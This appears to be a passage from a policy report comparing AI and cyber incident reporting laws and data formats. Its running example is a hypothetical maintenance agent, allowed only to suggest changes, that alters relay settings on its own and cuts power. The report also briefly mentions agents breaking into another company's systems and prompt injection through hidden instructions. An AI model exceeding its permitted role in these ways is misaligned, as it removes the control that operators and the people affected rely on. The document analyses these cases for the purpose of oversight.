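All these state laws apply to a small group of companies, identified largely by the computing power used to train a model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that much of the risk lies outside this group. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from computer to computer. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of them for finance and business.

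Because developers cannot observe incidents involving downloaded models, Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer to the organisation that deploys the agent. They would also decide which systems to include based on how independently an agent acts, where it operates and which tools it can use. The OCC uses similar reasoning in its advice to bank examiners.

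Focusing on frontier developers still has practical advantages. A regulator can supervise a dozen large companies, and those companies tend to encounter new kinds of failure first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and the most advanced models are a sensible place to start collecting it.

But not all of the 2026 cases fit that focus. The model that filed the visa applications was not one of Anthropic's most advanced. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their less advanced models. A bank that runs an agent built on a downloaded model has no duty under SB 53, even if the agent empties a customer's account.

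## How cyber incident reporting works and where AI events fit

Few AI-specific reporting laws cover a company that only runs an AI agent. But if the agent shuts down a system, the company may have to report it under cybersecurity rules. These rules are older and cover many more organisations, and the forms and trained staff for reporting are already in place. The main difficulty is that lawmakers wrote many of these rules with intruders in mind, and the rules differ on whether an incident must involve an intruder to be reportable.

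### The voluntary process

American guidance on handling cyber incidents is voluntary for private companies, as is the AI RMF. NIST's main text is SP 800-61r3, which uses a legal definition of a cyber incident that covers danger as well as damage. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces the guidance back to 1991. The first SP 800-61, from 2004, helped organisations without an incident response team set one up. The 2025 revision treats incident response as part of an organisation's overall security strategy.

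To do this, NIST wrote the revision as a profile of its Cybersecurity Framework, which predates the related AI RMF. The Cybersecurity Framework has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, such as assigning responsibilities, listing equipment and limiting access. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Teams use lessons from any stage to improve their preparation, so a team that discovers a missing log on the first day of an incident can fix the logging that week without waiting for a final review.

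Some of the framework's outcomes would apply unchanged to an AI incident. Under the Respond function, for example, an organisation establishes what happened and why, protects the integrity of its investigation records, and notifies the relevant people inside and outside the organisation. Like the AI RMF, the framework doesn't specify which authority to notify or how soon, but several cybersecurity laws do.

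### The legal duties

The broadest US duty to report cyber incidents comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, but companies do not have to report until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still awaiting approval on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

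The final text is not public, and according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), nobody outside government knows how far CISA has changed its proposal. Under that proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), companies in 16 sectors would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident once they reasonably believed it had occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. They would also have to keep logs and other evidence about a reported incident for two years. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) cites an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply.

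Under the proposal, a cyber incident is substantial if it leads to any one of four results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider

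CIRCIA requires reports only of incidents whose harmful result actually occurs. CISA explains that Congress left imminent danger out of the law, so an intrusion that a firewall blocks is not reportable. The incident must also take place "without lawful authority", a phrase that is much harder to apply to a company's own AI agent than to an intruder.

A 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) separately requires public companies in the United States to disclose material cyber incidents to investors on Form 8-K (Paul, Weiss, 2024). An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. These disclosures are public, while CIRCIA reports go to the government in confidence. When the SEC proposed the rule, critics feared that early publication would harm national security and that the rule would duplicate CIRCIA, according to the Atlantic Council's *Who's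 afraid of the SEC*.

The EU has two main cyber reporting laws. NIS2 is a directive that covers organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport and health. DORA is a regulation for banks, insurers and other financial firms.

| Rule | First report | Later reports | Does it need an unauthorised act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | When the company learns something substantially new | Yes, "without lawful authority" |
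| SEC rule | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | An amendment if important facts were missing | Yes, but an accident can qualify |
| NIS2 | 24 hours after the company becomes aware of a significant incident | 72 hours after awareness, then a final report a month after that notification | No |
| DORA | 4 hours after the firm classes the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after the first report, then a final report within a month | No |

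For AI, the last column matters more than the deadlines. A faulty update that takes a hospital's records offline can be a NIS2 incident even if nobody meant any harm. But the EU laws concern the security of systems and data, which excludes many AI failures. If a European bank's chatbot wrongly told customers they had missed payments, DORA probably would not apply, because the payment records would be correct and the bank's systems would be working.

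### Why reports come in stages

A company usually knows within a day that something has failed, but may not know why for weeks. The reporting stages in NIS2 follow that order. In the 24-hour warning, the company says whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. Within 72 hours, it gives a first assessment of the incident's severity. It can leave the root cause and remedies for the final report.

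Reporting in stages suits AI incidents well because their cause can be hard to identify early on. An intruder who has stolen an agent's password and an agent that has misread its task can leave very similar logs. If the company had to file its only report at 72 hours, it would be tempted to guess the cause or write something too vague to use.

CIRCIA has a looser version, which requires one report and a supplement whenever the company discovers substantial new information. Before CISA wrote its proposal, commenters suggested deadlines for supplements ranging from 12 hours after the discovery to a year after the incident. The European design is better for events that nobody yet understands, because NIS2 requires a company to report again after a month even if it is still investigating. Under CIRCIA, the company has to decide whether its new information is substantial. The European design also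 creates more paperwork, so it needs a significance threshold to exclude small faults.

### Cyber rules that do not match

AI reporting would join a system that already has serious inconsistencies. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security reviewed federal cyber reporting rules and counted 13 separate forms and 10 websites (quoted in Healey, 2026, *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*). Of 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three accepted another agency's form.

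The department made eight recommendations and proposed three changes to the law, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. One recommendation was for agencies to adopt a model definition of a reportable incident wherever practicable. CISA supported this and used much of the definition in its CIRCIA proposal. It could not use all of it because the model covers an incident that, while still under investigation, "could reasonably lead to" certain harms, and Congress had limited CIRCIA to harms that occur. A common definition for AI and cyber incidents would face the same obstacle wherever a statute already has its own wording.

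Progress since then has been slow. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Eighty contained reporting requirements that might duplicate others, though some of these concern security plans rather than incidents. *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) reports that representatives of three sectors said conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder. That evidence comes from a panel of only six, all from industry.

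In one of the panel's examples, described in Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), financial firms spoke of reporting the same incident to the credit union regulator, to CISA once its rule applies, and to the SEC. Each has its own deadline and definition. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

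Under the CIRCIA proposal, a company that gives another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time would not have to report again to CISA. This exception would apply only once CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement.

The electricity industry has a modest example of a shared form. Utilities report certain emergencies to the Department of Energy on Form OE-417, and they can use the same form for the cyber reports required by NERC, which sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid. They enter the facts only once, but still have to decide separately whether each requirement applies because the thresholds differ.

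CISA introduced a revised incident reporting form on 9 November 2026. The new form has fewer duplicate questions and uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). If three hospitals describe the same technique in the same words, an analyst can more easily see that one group may have attacked all three. CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, including gathering information. It has not said whether companies will use this form under CIRCIA.

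The EU is trying to simplify reporting forms and portals through separate measures. Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state writes its own reporting rules, so a company active in five countries could face five different forms. The common templates of 2026 are meant to make these forms more alike. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed a single entry point where a company would file one report, which the system would pass to the right authorities. It would cover NIS2, DORA and personal data breaches, among others. As proposed, it did not include serious incidents under the AI Act, so a company with an AI failure and a data breach would still have had to file in two places.

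Healey argues that none of this will work until governments know why they want each report. Every reporting duty should serve a specific public purpose, which should determine the deadline and the fields in the report.

This argument is persuasive, and it applies to AI at least as well. The US government wants early warning of agents that escape their limits. It may also want to know how often hiring software discriminates, but nobody needs that information within 72 hours. Sorting reporting duties by purpose will not remove all duplication, because two agencies may need the same facts at the same time, in which case a shared form helps.

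Pearl (2026), by contrast, argues in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* that automated compliance makes fixing these inefficiencies less important than ever. Software can copy the start time of an outage into ten forms, but it helps less when two laws differ on whether the outage was an incident, because someone is still accountable for that judgement.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

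Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products are safe. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants and AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. This duty is separate from the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

| Event | Latest date for the report |
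|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after awareness |

These are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the AI system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and may start with an incomplete report. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authority. That would close the gap in NIST's guidance, which doesn't clearly prompt a bank to warn its chatbot's vendor.

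None of this applies yet. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Older guidance, including pages from the European Commission and the law firm Latham & Watkins, still lists August 2026.

Article 73 also limits double reporting. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, it reports under the AI Act only when the incident breaches fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 addresses how the two sets of duties interact.

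The exemption depends on the provider's own duties, which could have odd results. An electricity company that builds its own AI system is both the provider and a company covered by NIS2, so it might have to file only the cyber report. If it buys the system from a small software firm that NIS2 doesn't cover, the firm would have to report the same failure under the AI Act.

Avoiding duplicate reports can also leave an authority without information it needs. A cyber authority may treat a report as a local power cut and close the file, while the product safety authority never learns that 50 other utilities use the same software. The exemption makes sense only if the first authority passes the report on to the second.

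### A power cut with no attacker

Suppose an electricity company has networks in Ohio and Belgium. Its protective relays disconnect a power line when they detect a fault. A contractor maintains the relays and keeps their settings on its own server. The company's AI maintenance agent is supposed to read those settings and suggest changes, but one morning it makes a change itself. The relays start disconnecting healthy lines, and 2,500 customers in Ohio and 1,500 in Belgium lose power for three hours. Assume for now that CIRCIA is in force as CISA proposed it.

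Within the first hour, engineers see that a setting was changed from the agent's account just before the power went out. They don't know whether an intruder stole the account, the agent read a document with a hidden instruction, or the agent acted on its own. They save the logs and suspend the account. They can reasonably suspect an attack at this point, so it is safest to assume that the deadlines under both CIRCIA and NIS2 run from the first hour.

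At hour three the contractor restores the old settings and the power returns. The contractor should also check its other customers' settings, although the cyber rules discussed here would not require it to do so on the company's behalf.

The NIS2 warning would be due at hour 25 if the incident is significant. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, "severe operational disruption". Three hours without power for 1,500 customers may not be severe enough, but the agent could have changed every relay in the file. The company would be wise to send the warning and say that it has not ruled out a malicious act.

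At hour 30 the investigators find that the agent misunderstood a maintenance note, and that its account had permission to edit the settings because of a mistake when the contractor set it up. Nobody stole the password, and nothing the agent read contained a hidden instruction.

This discovery could end the duty to report under CIRCIA. According to CISA, a company that doesn't know the cause of an incident must report it if the company reasonably believes that someone may have acted without lawful authority and the incident meets the other criteria. Once the company knows the cause for certain, it has to report only if someone did act without lawful authority.

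It is hard to say whether the agent acted without legal authority. The contractor owned the server and had agreed only to let the agent read and suggest, so the change went beyond what the owner allowed. But the agent used a valid account whose permissions let it make the change, and most people would call that a mistake, not an unlawful act. A court would probably look at what the company and the contractor had agreed, since an agent has no legal authority of its own.

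CISA's proposal also excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith in response to a specific request from the system's owner or operator. In one example close to this case, a service provider working within its contract accidentally misconfigures a company's device and causes an outage, which the company does not have to report. But the contractor in Ohio and Belgium never asked for this change, and the agent was working outside its permitted role. It is also doubtful that software counts as an "entity" that can act in good faith. The exclusion therefore fits this case poorly, and the company would still need to determine whether the change was made with lawful authority.

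Because its logs were good, this company found the cause at hour 30 and may not have to report to CISA, whereas a company with poor logs that still didn't know the cause at hour 73 would have to. That makes sense for a system meant to catch attacks, because an unexplained outage might be one. But it would be a poor way to count outages caused by AI agents, because the best-documented ones could be missing.

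At hour 73, the company sends its second NIS2 notification, which adds the suspected cause. It sends the final report a month later, when it can explain how the agent got the extra permission and what the company has changed.

In December 2026 the company's actual position is this:

| Duty | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Probably | It needs no attacker; the doubt is whether the outage was significant |
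| CIRCIA | No duty yet; unclear once in force | The final rule is pending, and "without lawful authority" is hard to apply |
| Department of Energy's Form OE-417 | Not for the size of the outage; unclear as a cyber event | 2,500 customers is far below the form's threshold of 50,000 for an hour |
| NERC's cyber reporting standard | Probably not | It covers the high-voltage grid, and local lines are usually outside it |
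| SEC rule | Almost certainly not | The outage is too small to matter to investors, even if the company has public shares |
| DORA | No | The company is not a financial firm |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | It does not apply until December 2027 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | The company does not develop frontier models |
| Federal practices on control incidents | Voluntary | The agent took a significant action that nobody instructed, outside its limits |

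Ordinary power outage rules may require further reports to the energy regulators in Ohio and Belgium. Those reports would record how many people lost power, but not necessarily that an AI agent was responsible.

Even once Article 73 applies, the outage might not have to be reported. A maintenance agent is high-risk only if its maker intends it as a safety component, and a three-hour outage is not irreversible. If the agent were high-risk and a customer who depended on a home ventilator had died, the provider would normally have at most 10 days to report, unless the exemption for equivalent duties applied.

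The US position would have been much simpler if investigators had found a hidden instruction at hour 30. The change would plainly have been an attack, so CIRCIA would apply if the outage was serious enough, and the event would probably not be a control incident. Different officials would want to know about it, even though the same 4,000 customers would have lost power for the same three hours.

The company can also report voluntarily. CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* offers guidance for organisations with no duty to report. But on the new CISA form, the company would have to choose among malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and an insider threat. An agent with a valid account is closest to an insider, although "threat" overstates an error by software that misread a note.

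### NIST's two projects and CISA's playbook

NIST's work on AI incidents comes from the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. Raunak and Cihon quote the plan's instruction to build AI into existing incident response standards and into the "fly-away kits" that response teams carry to emergencies. NIST plans to start with two projects, one on attacks and the other on misuse and malfunction.

The power cut belongs in the second project, since the agent malfunctioned and nobody attacked it. That placement could delay help for the company's response team, which will consult the cybersecurity guide first and won't know during the first 30 hours which kind of incident it has. NIST could solve this by starting both documents with the same steps, such as saving the agent's logs and suspending its account, which are right in either case.

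Nelson distinguishes three roles AI can play in a cyber incident. It can be the target. It can be a deceiver, writing convincing scam emails for an attacker or luring attackers into a trap for a defender. It can also multiply either side's efforts, for example by running a whole attack or spotting intruders. Only the target role meets the working definition NIST shares with CISA. Nelson leaves open what advice to give when only the attacker uses AI, but the victim's duty to report should be the same whether a person or a program broke in.

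That definition comes from CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which the agency's partnership with industry published in January 2025. The playbook explains how AI developers, suppliers and users can voluntarily share information about attacks and vulnerabilities with CISA and each other, and includes checklists of what to send. It is useful to a company that finds poisoned training data and wants to warn others, but much less useful to one whose agent has made a mistake, because its definition of an incident also includes the words "without lawful authority".

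Existing cyber incident reporting channels can take reports of most attacks on AI without changes, including stolen model weights and poisoned training data, as long as the report identifies the model. When an AI agent breaks into another company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the victim can report it like any other intrusion. The company that ran the agent would instead need to report why the agent's limits failed, and the usual forms have little space for that.

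Prompt injection is an attack, so cyber incident reporting suits it with one small addition. Investigators need the text that the agent read as well as the usual network records.

Incidents that AI agents cause without an attacker are the hardest to classify. In the EU, NIS2 already covers them if they disrupt a service seriously enough. In the United States, the final CIRCIA rule could settle the question by stating whether software that exceeds its operator's limits acts without lawful authority. Including such software would make many minor faults reportable unless the four impact tests excluded them, while leaving it out would make voluntary reporting the only federal route for many of the outages these agents cause.

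Many other AI harms, such as those from the biased hiring tool or a chatbot that encourages self-harm, don't belong in cyber channels. A cyber analyst could do little with a report of one except forward it, and in most cases no federal office collects such reports.

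## A common format for AI and cyber reports

If an AI agent causes a power cut, the electricity company may have to describe it to a cyber authority, a product safety authority and an energy regulator, each on a different form. With a common format, the company could record the facts once and send them to all three. Such a format consists of defined fields, called data elements, such as the date of detection or the type of harm, and rules for filling them in. Several organisations have drafted common formats for AI incidents, while cybersecurity has long had formats for exchanging information about flaws and attacks.

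### The OECD's 29 criteria

Most of the newer formats build on the OECD's list of reporting criteria, published in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The paper started with 88 possible criteria from four sources, none of which is a cyber incident reporting scheme: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, product recall portal and scheme for classifying AI systems. It kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

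| Group | Criteria | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 9 | Title\*, description\*, AI's role in the incident\*, submitter\*, supporting material\*, date, country, name and version of the system, developer or deployer |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity\*, type of harm\*, amount of harm, unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | 3 | Who was affected, effects on human rights, AI principles involved |
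| Economic context | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 1 | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 3 | Link to the model, usage rights, interaction between AI systems |
| Task and output | 2 | The system's task and its degree of autonomy |
| Other | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else |

The asterisks mark the seven mandatory criteria. A report on the power cut could meet all seven with a title, a sentence of description, a link to a news article, the submitter's details and three choices from lists: "direct cause", "incident" and "critical infrastructure". The report would be valid without the date, the country, the company or the AI system. A careful submitter would mention these in the description, but nobody could then sort reports by date or find every report about the same product.

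The OECD wants anyone to be able to report an incident, including an affected customer who doesn't know which AI system was responsible. That is a good reason to keep the system's version optional for the public, but it doesn't apply to a company reporting its own incident. Perset and colleagues allow for this by letting adopters of the framework make more criteria mandatory.

The only date on the list is that of the first known occurrence. A report on the false tip to the Philadelphia police would give 18 July, but would not show that Anthropic took roughly ten weeks to discover the tip. The severity options run from "hazard" to "disaster", so a near miss can go on the form even though the OECD's definition of an incident excludes it.

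### The planned ISO standard

In spring 2025, the OECD presented its framework to the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, and asked the committee to turn it into a standard. The result is ISO/IEC 25870. According to Garris, who edits it, the working draft in May 2026 had 36 data elements in five categories: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis, and other. The largest category is incident information, which describes the harm.

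The original proposal, BSI's *Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, covered reports of incidents "that have occurred", and the working draft adds near misses. More changes are likely, since the text must go through three more drafts before publication, planned for 19 October 2027. The project's status page, ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, lists it as under development.

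The standard deliberately leaves five matters to others:

- how to design and run a reporting system
- who should own and operate it
- which incidents to report
- who is responsible for reporting them
- who should receive the reports

These omissions make the standard easier to adopt, because a hospital regulator and a cyber agency can use the same elements without agreeing on anything else. But they also mean that the electricity company could complete all 36 elements and still not know whether to send the report to a Belgian authority, to CISA or to nobody.

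Article 73 of the EU AI Act, on serious incidents, begins to apply to some high-risk systems on 2 December 2027, about six weeks after the ISO standard's target date. Authorities that want to use its elements from the first day will have to prepare their forms from a draft.

Garris expects the standard to complement existing reporting forms by adding a description of the AI system and a fuller account of the harm. The drafters have compared it with American and European medical device reports, consumer product reports, the AI Act and California's SB 53. The cybersecurity sources they have analysed so far are CVE and MITRE ATLAS, which catalogue vulnerabilities and attack techniques. Comparing the standard with cyber incident forms, such as CISA's or those under NIS2, would be more useful to a company that has to report the same event as both an AI incident and a cyber incident.

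### ETSI's machine-readable record

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and information technology, has already turned the OECD's list into a specification for software. *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026) defines a "container", a record with a fixed set of 30 fields in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The fields are the OECD's 29 criteria and the specification's version number. Only the version number and the OECD's seven mandatory criteria are required, so the date of the incident is still optional.

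The specification needs correcting before companies can rely on it. Its severity list includes "incident" twice and leaves out "disaster". The JSON schema, which programs would use to check a record, lacks several commas and closing quotation marks, so software would reject it as printed. These mistakes are easy to fix, but if two companies fix them differently, their records may not match.

The companion document, ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), describes how to find incident records without a central database. Anyone can run a directory that lists incident databases, specifications and other directories, and can copy entries from someone else's. An entry needs only the version of the specification and the resource's type, name, address and contact. ETSI modelled this on Global CVE, a decentralised system for vulnerability information that Luxembourg's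 computer incident response centre supports. The design suits governments that would not agree to share one database. But it does not show whether records in two databases describe the same incident.

A shared incident number would show this. ETSI defines an identifier as a string that uniquely identifies an AI incident, but the container has no field for one. Duplicate reports are common. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) states that, as of March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports covering 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the authority receiving an initial report assign a number, which the company then repeats in its follow-up and final reports. If an event is reported to several authorities, each later report would also need to include the first authority's number.

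The number should also not depend on the incident's classification. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a proposed database of AI agent failures, gives each incident a permanent identifier and stores its classification separately, as cybersecurity does with vulnerabilities. In the power cut, the company could change the classification from "possible attack" to "malfunction" and keep the same number.

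ETSI's work draws on decades of cyber information exchange, but the first two parts do not map their fields onto any existing cyber format. While preparing them, ETSI found that people working on AI safety and AI security needed different information, and it plans a separate security container as Part 3. Until that exists, a directory can list a cyber database alongside an AI one, which makes both easier to find but does not make their records comparable.

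### Safeguards and infrastructure

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose nine components for mandatory reports:

- type of event
- type of harm
- mechanism of harm
- severity factors
- technical information
- context and circumstances
- entities and individuals
- incident response
- ethical impact

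Under context, they include the safeguards and policies already in place, which the OECD's list lacks. They found that transport and healthcare reporting systems record these more rigorously than AI databases do. For the power cut, the entry would list the suggest-only rule and the contractor's mistake that defeated it. Another utility with a similar agent would probably want to know this first.

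Their severity factors are also more detailed than the OECD's and include how long the harm lasted, how often it happened, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether the people affected could challenge the system's output or opt out of it. Customers can't opt out of a protective relay, so a fairly short power cut caused by one may deserve more attention than a longer failure of an optional chatbot.

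Dixon and Frase would require the technical information to include system cards, model cards and datasheets, which describe how a system works, its intended uses, and its training data. These would help an investigator, but a company that bought its agent may not have them. It would be more practical for the deployer to identify the product and the authority to get the documents from the developer.

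*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) covers electricity more closely. Its schema has 30 fields, including four for details from the submitter that the public would not see. Other fields record the application's version, the severity and the causes. Agarwal and Nene found no fields for these in the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC. They also provide categories for failures in sectors such as telecommunications and energy.

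The power cut fits several of these categories. Its type could be "network disruption", whose examples include a power grid failure, or "AI mismanagement", which includes faulty AI decisions. Its severity could be "moderate", for a regional outage, or "low", for a brief interruption. Two utilities could reasonably choose differently, so the categories need numerical thresholds. For example, a regulator could set the boundary between low and moderate in customer-hours. An outage that leaves 4,000 customers without power for three hours amounts to 12,000 customer-hours.

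| | OECD | ETSI | Dixon and Frase | Agarwal and Nene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 29 criteria | 30 fields | 9 components | 30 fields |
| Incident number | No | Defined, but has no field | No | Yes |
| Date of the event | First occurrence, optional | First occurrence, optional | Start and end | Yes |
| Date of detection | No | No | No | No |
| System version | Optional | Optional | No separate element | Yes |
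| Degree of autonomy | Optional | Optional | No separate element | No |
| Existing safeguards | No | No | Yes | No |

The date of detection is the most useful field that AI reporting could copy from cybersecurity. None of the four has this field, although the European Commission's template does. Without it, an authority cannot check whether a company met a deadline that starts when the company detects the incident.

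### What CVE, STIX and ATLAS can express

The cyber formats work well when there is a flaw or an attacker to describe. A CVE identifier is a number for one publicly known software vulnerability, so a supplier, a customer and a government agency can be sure they mean the same flaw. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a system for reporting flaws in AI, converts reports of prompt injection, model extraction and data poisoning into fields that CVE can use. These include the attacker's route, the privileges the attacker needs, and the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The same reports can also go into a separate database of AI vulnerabilities that covers ethics and performance as well as security.

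The power cut would probably not get a CVE number. There was no attacker, so the fields about the attacker's route and privileges would be empty. The wrong permission was a mistake on one contractor's server, so other users would have nothing to patch. If investigators found that the agent's software ignored read-only limits at every customer, that would be a product flaw and might well qualify. The company could then cite the number in its incident report, but it would still have to explain when the power went out and whom it affected.

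STIX is a standard language for describing cyber threats and countermeasures in a form software can read, and TAXII is the companion standard for sending those descriptions between organisations. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposes adding AI fields to both, so that companies could exchange details of model poisoning and prompt injection through their existing systems. Cisco sells security products and would benefit from this, but the proposal is a sensible way to avoid building a second network.

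STIX could describe parts of the power cut, such as the agent's account and the company's countermeasures. Version 2.1 has an incident object, but it holds little more than a name and a description. Organisations could define a STIX extension with fields for AI failures, but the recipient's software would have to support it. Security teams also use STIX feeds largely to find threats they can block, and a report that an agent misread a maintenance note contains no such threat.

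MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, similar to the ATT&CK catalogue used in CISA's new form. MITRE also runs an AI incident sharing scheme, in which organisations submit incidents and receive anonymised information about incidents at other organisations. If a hidden instruction had caused the power cut, the company could have recorded prompt injection as the technique. ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it has no entry for a mistake that an agent makes without an attacker.

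*The Agent Incident Registry* makes links to CVE and ATLAS optional, so a company does not have to report an attack that did not happen just to complete the form. It does not treat a missing link as evidence that no link exists or that no attack occurred.

Widening the definition of security would help only a little. *Position* (2024), which proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents, defines security to include a system's reliability. The power cut might qualify under that definition, because the maintenance agent was arguably unreliable. A hiring tool that consistently marks down older applicants would still not qualify, because it is reliable.

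### The power cut, field by field

The next table compares the elements of a useful AI incident report with a typical cyber incident form. "Same" means that an existing cyber field works for AI incidents without changes, "adaptable" means that an existing field needs new options or instructions, and "missing" means that the form needs a new field. Cyber forms differ, so some will fit AI incidents better or worse than the table shows.

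| Element | Status | Entry for the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Report number | Same | Assigned by the first authority, repeated to the others |
| Reporting organisation and contact | Same | The electricity company and its incident manager |
| Start, detection and end | Same | Hour 0; within the first hour; hour 3 |
| Location | Same | Ohio and Belgium |
| Affected systems | Same | The contractor's settings server and the protective relays |
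| Effect on service | Same | 4,000 customers without power for three hours |
| Response | Same | Account suspended, old settings restored |
| Other organisations involved | Adaptable | The contractor; the agent's developer, if different from the company |
| Cause | Adaptable | First report: unknown, attack possible. Final report: the agent misread a maintenance note |
| Permissions | Adaptable | The account could edit settings because of the contractor's mistake |
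| Severity | Adaptable | Local and temporary, but the agent could have changed every relay in the file |
| Evidence | Adaptable | Server logs, and the note and other material the agent read |
| Harm to people's health | Adaptable | None known; check customers who depend on medical equipment |
| Model and version | Missing | The exact version running that morning |
| Task and instructions | Missing | Read the relay settings and suggest changes |
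| Autonomy allowed and used | Missing | Allowed to suggest; made a change without approval |
| Harm to people's rights | Missing | None known |

The facts about who, when and where, and about equipment and repairs, transfer almost unchanged, so a company can take them from the cyber report it is already writing. The adaptable fields mostly need a way to record that there was no attack. On CISA's form, for example, an option for "authorised software exceeded its limits" would cover the power cut and many similar events.

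The missing fields concern the AI system itself and people's rights. Some cyber forms include a field for the software version, but usually for software that an intruder exploited. If a report included the exact model version, other customers could check whether they run the same one, and the developer could try to reproduce the mistake.

A report needs two entries for autonomy, one for how the system was designed to act and one for how it acted in the incident. The OECD's field allows only one, the system's "maximum autonomy level", with options from a system that only supports a human to one that acts with no human involved. The company designed its agent to make suggestions for a person to approve, which is near the low end, but that morning it acted alone. Entering the low level would hide what went wrong, and entering the high level would misdescribe the design. Sidhu and colleagues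 separate intended use from actual use in their template, and the same division would work for autonomy.

The rights field adds nothing to the report on the power cut, but it would be the most important entry in the report on the biased hiring tool. The hiring tool report would also need the number of applicants affected and the group they belonged to. Many of the cyber fields, such as the affected server and the time of recovery, would be irrelevant or misleading in that report, since nothing was out of service.

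### Fixed choices and free text

Fixed choices make reports easier to count and compare, and they can also protect privacy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which examines reports about AI agents, recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains many incidents. If only one report in a public database concerns an AI agent at a Belgian electricity company, readers may work out which company it is. The broader category "AI agent, energy" hides the company better but is less useful to an engineer who works on relays. *Beyond Predictable Paths* acknowledges this trade-off and suggests different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing an incident and for court cases.

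The case for narratives is stronger when a failure is new. In the first hour of the power cut, no category would have fitted, because nobody knew what had happened. Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if a list of AI methods was written before the current generation of models, most incidents would now fall under "other". Revising the list solves that problem but makes new figures harder to compare with old ones.

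Free text often leaves out what investigators need, as Handley and colleagues found with medical device reports. Language models can now read thousands of narratives and suggest likely causes, which makes free text much easier to analyse, but they cannot recover missing details such as a version number.

A good form would therefore use fixed fields for facts the company can look up, and a short narrative for the order of events. Sidhu and colleagues ask reporters to describe in the narrative what the system did or failed to do, and to put suspected causes in a separate section. In the first hour, the company could write that the agent's account changed a relay setting and that healthy lines then disconnected. That description would still be correct at hour 30, unlike a statement that an intruder had changed the settings.

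The authority could keep the full narrative and publish only the fixed fields. Companies could still claim confidentiality for individual fields, as Tesla has done with its crash reports, so the rules would have to specify which ones are always public.

### One form or a shared core

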